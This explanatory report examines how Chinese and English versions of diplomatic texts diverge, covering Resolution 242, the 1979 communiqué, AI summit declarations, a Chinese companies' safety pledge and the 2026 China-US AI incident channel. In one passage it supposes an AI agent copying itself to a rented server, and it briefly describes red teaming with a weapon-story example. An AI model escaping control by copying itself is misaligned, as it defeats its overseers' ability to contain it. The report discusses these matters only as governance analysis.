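Companies can agree on which language version of a contract prevails. If they instead give two versions equal force, a court applying China's Civil Code presumes that the words mean the same in both. It resolves any difference by considering the contract's terms, nature and purpose, as well as good faith. Choosing one prevailing version avoids uncertainty about how a court would resolve such a difference.

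### UN resolutions and summit declarations

The UN does not rank the language versions of a General Assembly resolution. Diplomats usually negotiate in English, so the other versions mostly begin as translations. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention does not apply directly because a resolution is not a treaty. However, the International Court of Justice has used the convention's general rules as guidance when reading Security Council resolutions.

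The UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations to governments, as are most summit declarations. A court is therefore unlikely ever to decide whether 可靠 in resolution 78/265 means "reliable" or "secure".

A difference in wording can still have political effects. A government can quote the version that suits it, and others can accuse it of breaking a promise. Officials may also copy their own language version into national rules, which would turn a difference between two recommendations into a difference between two laws.

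### "Territories" and "des territoires"

The best-known dispute over a UN text concerns Security Council Resolution 242, which the Council adopted in November 1967, five months after Israel captured land from Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The English version calls for Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version uses *des territoires occupés*, which would normally mean "from the occupied territories", implying all of them. French would normally use *de territoires* for an unspecified part.

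Israel argues that the English text allows it to keep some land. British drafters wrote the resolution in English and resisted pressure to add "the" or "all". The text also refers to "secure and recognized boundaries", which might differ from the old ceasefire lines.

Arab governments and France have relied on the French wording. The resolution's preamble supports their reading, since it stresses that countries may not acquire territory by war. When the Council voted, the French ambassador called the French text equally authentic and free of ambiguity. Russian and Chinese have no articles, so those versions could not settle the question. Governments still disagree almost 60 years later.

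### "Acknowledges" and 承认

China and the United States established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979 with a joint communiqué in both languages. In the English text, the American government "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. For "acknowledges", the Chinese text uses 承认, which can mean "admit" or "acknowledge" but in diplomacy usually means "recognise". The Chinese text uses the same word where, in the English text, the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing as China's sole legal government.

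A Chinese reader therefore sees one verb where an English reader sees two. The Americans could say that they had only taken note of China's claim to Taiwan, while the Chinese text suggested that they had accepted it. The two governments' 1972 communiqué had used a weaker Chinese verb, 认识到 ("is aware of"), for the same English verb, "acknowledges".

American senators noticed the difference within weeks. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told them that the United States regarded the English text, and therefore the word "acknowledge", as binding. But the communiqué has no clause giving the English text priority, and China has never accepted that it has priority. Article 33 would help little even if both countries treated the communiqué as a treaty, because no reading fully reconciles accepting a claim with merely noting it.

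### Leaving a text ambiguous on purpose

Language versions differ partly because translators make mistakes, but *Beyond Multilingualism* (Schilling, 2010) also attributes differences between equally authentic EU texts to "the ruses of politicians". Diplomats call deliberately unclear wording "constructive ambiguity", a phrase often associated with Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the 1972 communiqué.

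Ambiguity can be useful because it lets governments cooperate on other matters when neither can give way on one point. In 1979, China could not give up its claim to Taiwan, and the American government could not openly endorse it. They agreed on wording that each could defend at home, then opened embassies and began to trade on a large scale. Resolution 242 was also ambiguous, yet Egypt and Israel cited it in their 1979 peace treaty, under which Israel returned the whole Sinai Peninsula.

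The objection to an ambiguous text is that it only postpones the dispute. By the time it resurfaces, each government may have spent decades building policies on its own reading and telling its citizens that the other side agreed. China now accuses the United States of breaking its promises on Taiwan, some of which American officials say they never made.

Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more depends on the text's purpose. A vague phrase does little damage if it only keeps negotiations going, as "human control" did in the talks on autonomous weapons. It is much more dangerous in an agreement that people have to apply quickly. Suppose China and the United States promised to warn each other of any "loss of control" over an AI system without defining the term. Chinese officials using the Tsinghua researchers' broader definition might expect a warning about a system that an American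 laboratory considered under control, and the two governments might discover the disagreement only during an emergency.

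## Declarations and pledges issued in both Chinese and English

China has endorsed several international declarations on AI alongside Western governments, and large Chinese developers have published safety pledges in both Chinese and English. Translation has changed few of the commitments in these texts, mainly because the texts contain few commitments. Wording matters more in the 2026 agreement between China and the United States to tell each other about AI incidents, because officials may have to act on it within hours.

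### Three summits and a joint declaration

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 came from a British summit and was negotiated in English. Chinese readers know it mostly through translations by journalists and researchers. France and China issued their joint declaration on AI in May 2024, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Paris. Its Chinese and French texts have equal standing, while the English version is only a translation.

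China next endorsed a summit statement in February 2025, at the Paris summit hosted by France and India. The statement had more than 60 signatories, including China, the EU, India and Japan, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The United States and Britain did not sign. A year later, China and the United States were both among the more than 80 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Neither summit produced a Chinese text equal in standing to the English.

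The table compares the key wording of these four texts with that of the Chinese companies' pledge and the US-China agreement, both discussed later in this section.

| Text | Term | Who must act | Strength of the wording | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "safety testing" | Developers of the most powerful AI | They have a "particularly strong responsibility" | No method |
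| France-China, May 2024 | 安全、可靠和可信 ("safe, reliable and trustworthy") | Both governments | Fully committed to promoting such AI | No method |
| Chinese companies, December 2024 | 安全 ("safety and security") | 17 companies | A voluntary promise | An industry think tank asked for details |
| Paris, February 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | The signatories | "Ensuring", in a list of priorities | Discussion at later meetings |
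| New Delhi, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | Governments and industry | Voluntary | No method |
| US-China, September 2026 | AI or "SI" incidents | Both governments | "Agreed" to set up a channel | Whether the channel exists |

The Bletchley Declaration's passage on testing says roughly what AI developers should do. But developers did not sign the declaration, and the governments that signed it did not promise to require testing. Using 必须 ("must") in the Chinese translation would have made the passage sound stricter without binding any company.

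All the signatories endorsed the same English sentence, but their duties differ, and the declaration allows approaches to vary with national circumstances and laws. China's pre-launch tests for chatbots deal largely with the content of their answers. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, while Britain relies on voluntary tests. A Chinese regulator and a British minister could both truthfully say that their country's developers carry out safety testing, even if the tests they mean share almost no questions.

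The France-China declaration uses almost the same three adjectives as the Chinese version of UN resolution 78/265, which the General Assembly had adopted weeks earlier, so its 可靠 probably stands for "secure" again. Neither reading changes what the governments have to do, because a full commitment to "promoting" something sets no minimum. The easiest promise to check was China's more modest statement that it was willing to take part in France's 2025 summit, which it did. Concordia AI notes that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing went as Xi's special representative, whereas China had sent a vice minister to Bletchley.

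The Paris statement's title includes the phrase "for People and the Planet", which Chinese state media translated as 造福人类与地球, "to benefit humanity and the planet". The change from "people" to "humanity" has no practical effect, because the statement gives neither a claim against anyone. Concordia AI judges that the summit failed to produce concrete safety protocols. The United States and Britain refused to sign for reasons unrelated to translation. Britain's government wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security, and US Vice-President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

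The New Delhi declaration's list, "secure, trustworthy and robust", omits "safe". English readers may connect the omission with the renaming of the British and American safety institutes, but Chinese readers probably can't see it. A translator who does not need 安全 for "safe" would naturally use it for "secure", so the Chinese list would still begin with the same word as the earlier lists. The omission removed no duty, because the declaration refers to voluntary initiatives and sets no safety requirements.

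### What the Chinese companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI safety commitments, 人工智能安全承诺. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI. The organiser was the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with the think tank CAICT. By Concordia AI's summary, the companies promised to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams
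- test their models rigorously, for example by red teaming
- strengthen data security
- make AI software and hardware more secure
- be more transparent and enable outside oversight
- research the safety of advanced AI, especially agents and robots

In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, for example by asking it for a story that explains how to build a weapon.

The China Media Project points out that the English version of the pledge translates the single word 安全 as "safety and security". The commitment is the same in both languages. A company that tested its model for accidental harm but ignored hackers would fall short of both the English text and a normal reading of the Chinese.

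CAICT asked the companies to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. It referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describe how the two American companies handle dangerous capabilities. None of the summit declarations provided for this much follow-up, but CAICT had no power to penalise a company that sent nothing.

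Concordia AI compares the pledge with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries, including three Chinese companies, signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024. Both are voluntary and cover transparency and safety research. The Seoul commitments put more emphasis on thresholds, the levels of risk that a company decides in advance not to accept.

The difference would matter if testers found that a model gave a novice some real help with growing a dangerous virus. A company that had followed the Seoul text would already have set a limit on such help and promised not to release a model that it could not bring below that limit. A company that had signed only the Chinese pledge would have kept its promise to test by running the test, and that promise would not require it to hold the model back, though it still might.

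### The dispute over convergence

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment sees "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on safeguards against catastrophic risk, and treats the pledge as evidence. His colleague Matt Sheehan argues more broadly that the term 安全 has begun to include such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further, writing that China cares about the same safety risks as his company.

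Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project who reports all three views, thinks they mistake a shared phrase for a shared idea. Colville argues that the companies probably understand "AI safety and security" as the Party does, with political security first. The argument has three main pieces of evidence:

1. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to China's generative AI standard. It had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so they knew its contents when they signed.
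2. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped to write a set of sample test questions, which its makers marketed as a supplement. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and count some academic research and public art as extremism.
3. Chinese chatbots behave as the standard requires. Colville asked three models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and described the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's recommended some programmes but added praise for official ones. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

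The overlap of ten out of 17 is not evidence for Colville's explanation over Singer's, because China has a limited number of large AI developers and they join most of the country's technical committees. Even if the signatories had been thinking mainly of biological weapons, roughly the same companies would have helped to write the content standard, because they also have to sell chatbots in China. Colville adds that two scientists who worked on the standard had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. If anything, this suggests that the same people work on both kinds of risk.

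The sample questions show how their writers understood the political risks in the standard, but they are weak evidence about the pledge, which is a separate document. The chatbot test covered only three models and very few questions, though it does show that the content rules affect answers in English too. Colville put the question to DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, so the evasive answer probably came from the model's training rather than a filter on the company's own app. But neither Singer nor Sheehan denies that Chinese models avoid political subjects. A model that refuses to discuss Xinjiang can also refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, which Colville did not test.

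Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI have done substantial work on safety testing. Some of the tests look for answers that China considers harmful to its national image. Others check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, much as foreign laboratories do. The quality of the tests is sometimes unclear, according to the paper. But CAICT helped to oversee the pledge, and these institutions evidently use "safety" for both kinds of risk. The pledge also addresses agents and robots, which would be odd if its drafters had cared only about political content.

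Colville's argument about priorities is stronger. Officials can delay a chatbot's launch over its political answers, but nobody will stop it because the company skipped a test for chemical weapons. Engineers with a week left therefore have a strong reason to spend it on the questions that the authorities will ask. Colville also thinks talks on catastrophic risk are worth having, so Colville and Singer disagree less in practice than the rhetoric suggests.

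The pledge is therefore reasonable evidence that large Chinese developers include catastrophic risk in 安全, but it shows little about how much they do to address it. The companies' replies to CAICT could show more. For example, a test dataset with 5,000 questions on politics and 20 on biology would show that a company applies "safety and security" mainly to political content, whether it uses the Chinese or the English term.

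The same doubt applies to red teaming. Colville treats the standard's question-bank tests as red teaming, and a company could count those tests towards the pledge without testing for anything a Western laboratory would call catastrophic.

### China's safety institute and its two names

At a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched a body they described as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

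The body's Chinese and English names differ in three ways. "Safety" comes first in English, and foreign readers will connect it with the British and American institutes. "Development" comes first in Chinese, as it does in the Party's usual formula about balancing development and security. The Chinese name also includes "research", which is missing from the English. Finally, the body is a "network" in Chinese but an "association" in English, which sounds like an organisation with members, officers and rules.

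"Network" is the more accurate word, because Singer and colleagues describe a coalition of existing institutions that keep their independence. Its members include Tsinghua University, which supplies the coalition's address and telephone number, and two think tanks under the industry ministry. One of the think tanks, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent the development side.

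The description "China's AI safety institute" is more misleading than either name, because the British and American institutes test advanced models themselves, while CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. In June 2025 it showed few signs of taking on testing or other domestic work. It has no duty to test models and no power to make a company hand one over. A foreign official who wanted a Chinese model tested would have to approach one of its members. CnAISDA's leaders say they have the government's support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, though the exact relationship is unclear.

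### Two accounts of the May 2026 agreement

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and published separate summaries. The Americans called the meeting "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In diplomatic English, "candid" usually means that the two sides disagreed. The American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

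President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but he gave no agenda. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, so the American account came from interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "protocol" on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails, but it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing.

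The two accounts were compatible, but Bessent described a larger commitment. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned only talks, while Bessent said the talks were meant to help stop the spread of models. A Chinese official who had read only the ministry's statement would not have known that China was supposed to help with this. Such an effort could directly affect Chinese developers, because many of them publish their models for anyone to download.

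Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but warned that "AI security" should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested narrow subjects, including a dialogue on terminology.

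Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that they had taken place during the eighth round of trade negotiations. The ministry called them the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) omits the mechanism, which could make readers forget the Geneva meeting. Yicai's Chinese report of the same statement, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), includes it in the headline.

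### "AI" and "super intelligence"

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official English text of both lists, and CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) gives the Chinese text.

| | White House | Chinese government, in English | Chinese government, in Chinese |
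|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" | 人工智能对话 |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" | 同意建立 ("agree to establish") |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 今年11月 ("this November") |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | 人工智能事件 ("AI incidents") |

The two texts in the first row describe the same talks and make the same commitment in different words. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", so the American government now uses "SI" for the technology in general.

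The American term could still be misunderstood in translation. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and its Chinese equivalent, 超级智能, has the same meaning. To a Chinese official reading a literal translation of the White House's text, the channel would seem to cover only incidents with such systems. An ordinary AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers might not qualify.

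The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list of eight results does not mention this agreement and uses 人工智能 throughout. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and Trump of cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". A reader who did not know about Trump's preference might think the two leaders had discussed two technologies.

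The difference between "by November" and "in November" is smaller, but a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording.

### What counts as an incident

Both governments promised a channel for "incidents", and here the shared word may hide different duties, because neither list defines it. Officials and journalists have described the scope in several ways:

- Before the Washington summit, Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, described a system for incidents that threaten national security.
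- Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) has "AI-related incidents", which could include a fire at a data centre.
- In a speech on 10 November, Bessent referred to "serious incidents", as ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

If an AI agent in a Shanghai laboratory copied itself to a rented server and staff deleted the copy an hour later, that would certainly be an AI-related incident. It might not be a serious one, since nobody was hurt, and it probably would not threaten American national security. Chinese officials could decide in good faith not to disclose it, and American officials who learned of it later could accuse them of breaking the agreement.

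The word 安全 could cause a second problem because it can mean either safety or security. An official who sent a warning about an 人工智能安全事件 (an AI safety or security incident) could mean an accident or an attack. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian warns that governments may find it harder to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that this could destabilise a crisis. A channel would help only if its messages made the difference clear. The September text avoids the ambiguity by writing 人工智能事件 (AI incident), without 安全. The two governments could prevent it in warnings by agreeing on a form with separate boxes for safety and security incidents.

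Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue will discuss in November") that the two countries first agree on what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a government that does not report. According to the article, later cooperation will be impossible if the two sides define "major risk" differently.

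Almost the same questions determine whether a text contains a commitment, and the September agreement answers few of them. Both governments must act, but neither has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The agreement sets no time limit for a warning. An outsider could find out whether the channel exists, but not whether a government had failed to report an incident.

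### November 2026

Bessent's speech gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. Besides the channel, he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's "security risks" and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

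"Judgment" and "control" can describe different arrangements, as they do in the talks on autonomous weapons, but neither government promised a particular one here. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) has "safety" in its headline where Xinhua's English version of Xi's other phrase has "security". The Chinese word is almost certainly 安全, which can be translated either way. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

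The American and Chinese governments also disagree about how the dialogue fits into wider AI governance. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo Jiakun whether China, after years of calling for broader rules on ethics and human control, had accepted the American preference for a narrow arrangement on security and alerts. Guo did not answer directly. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制：愿同美方保持沟通交流* (2026), he repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and said that China was also willing to stay in touch with the United States through the dialogue.

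The November round was the easiest part of the agreement to check. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as scheduled for that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Abiri welcomes the channel but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong, and argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices on testing is related, but governments can do so without requiring any company to follow those practices.
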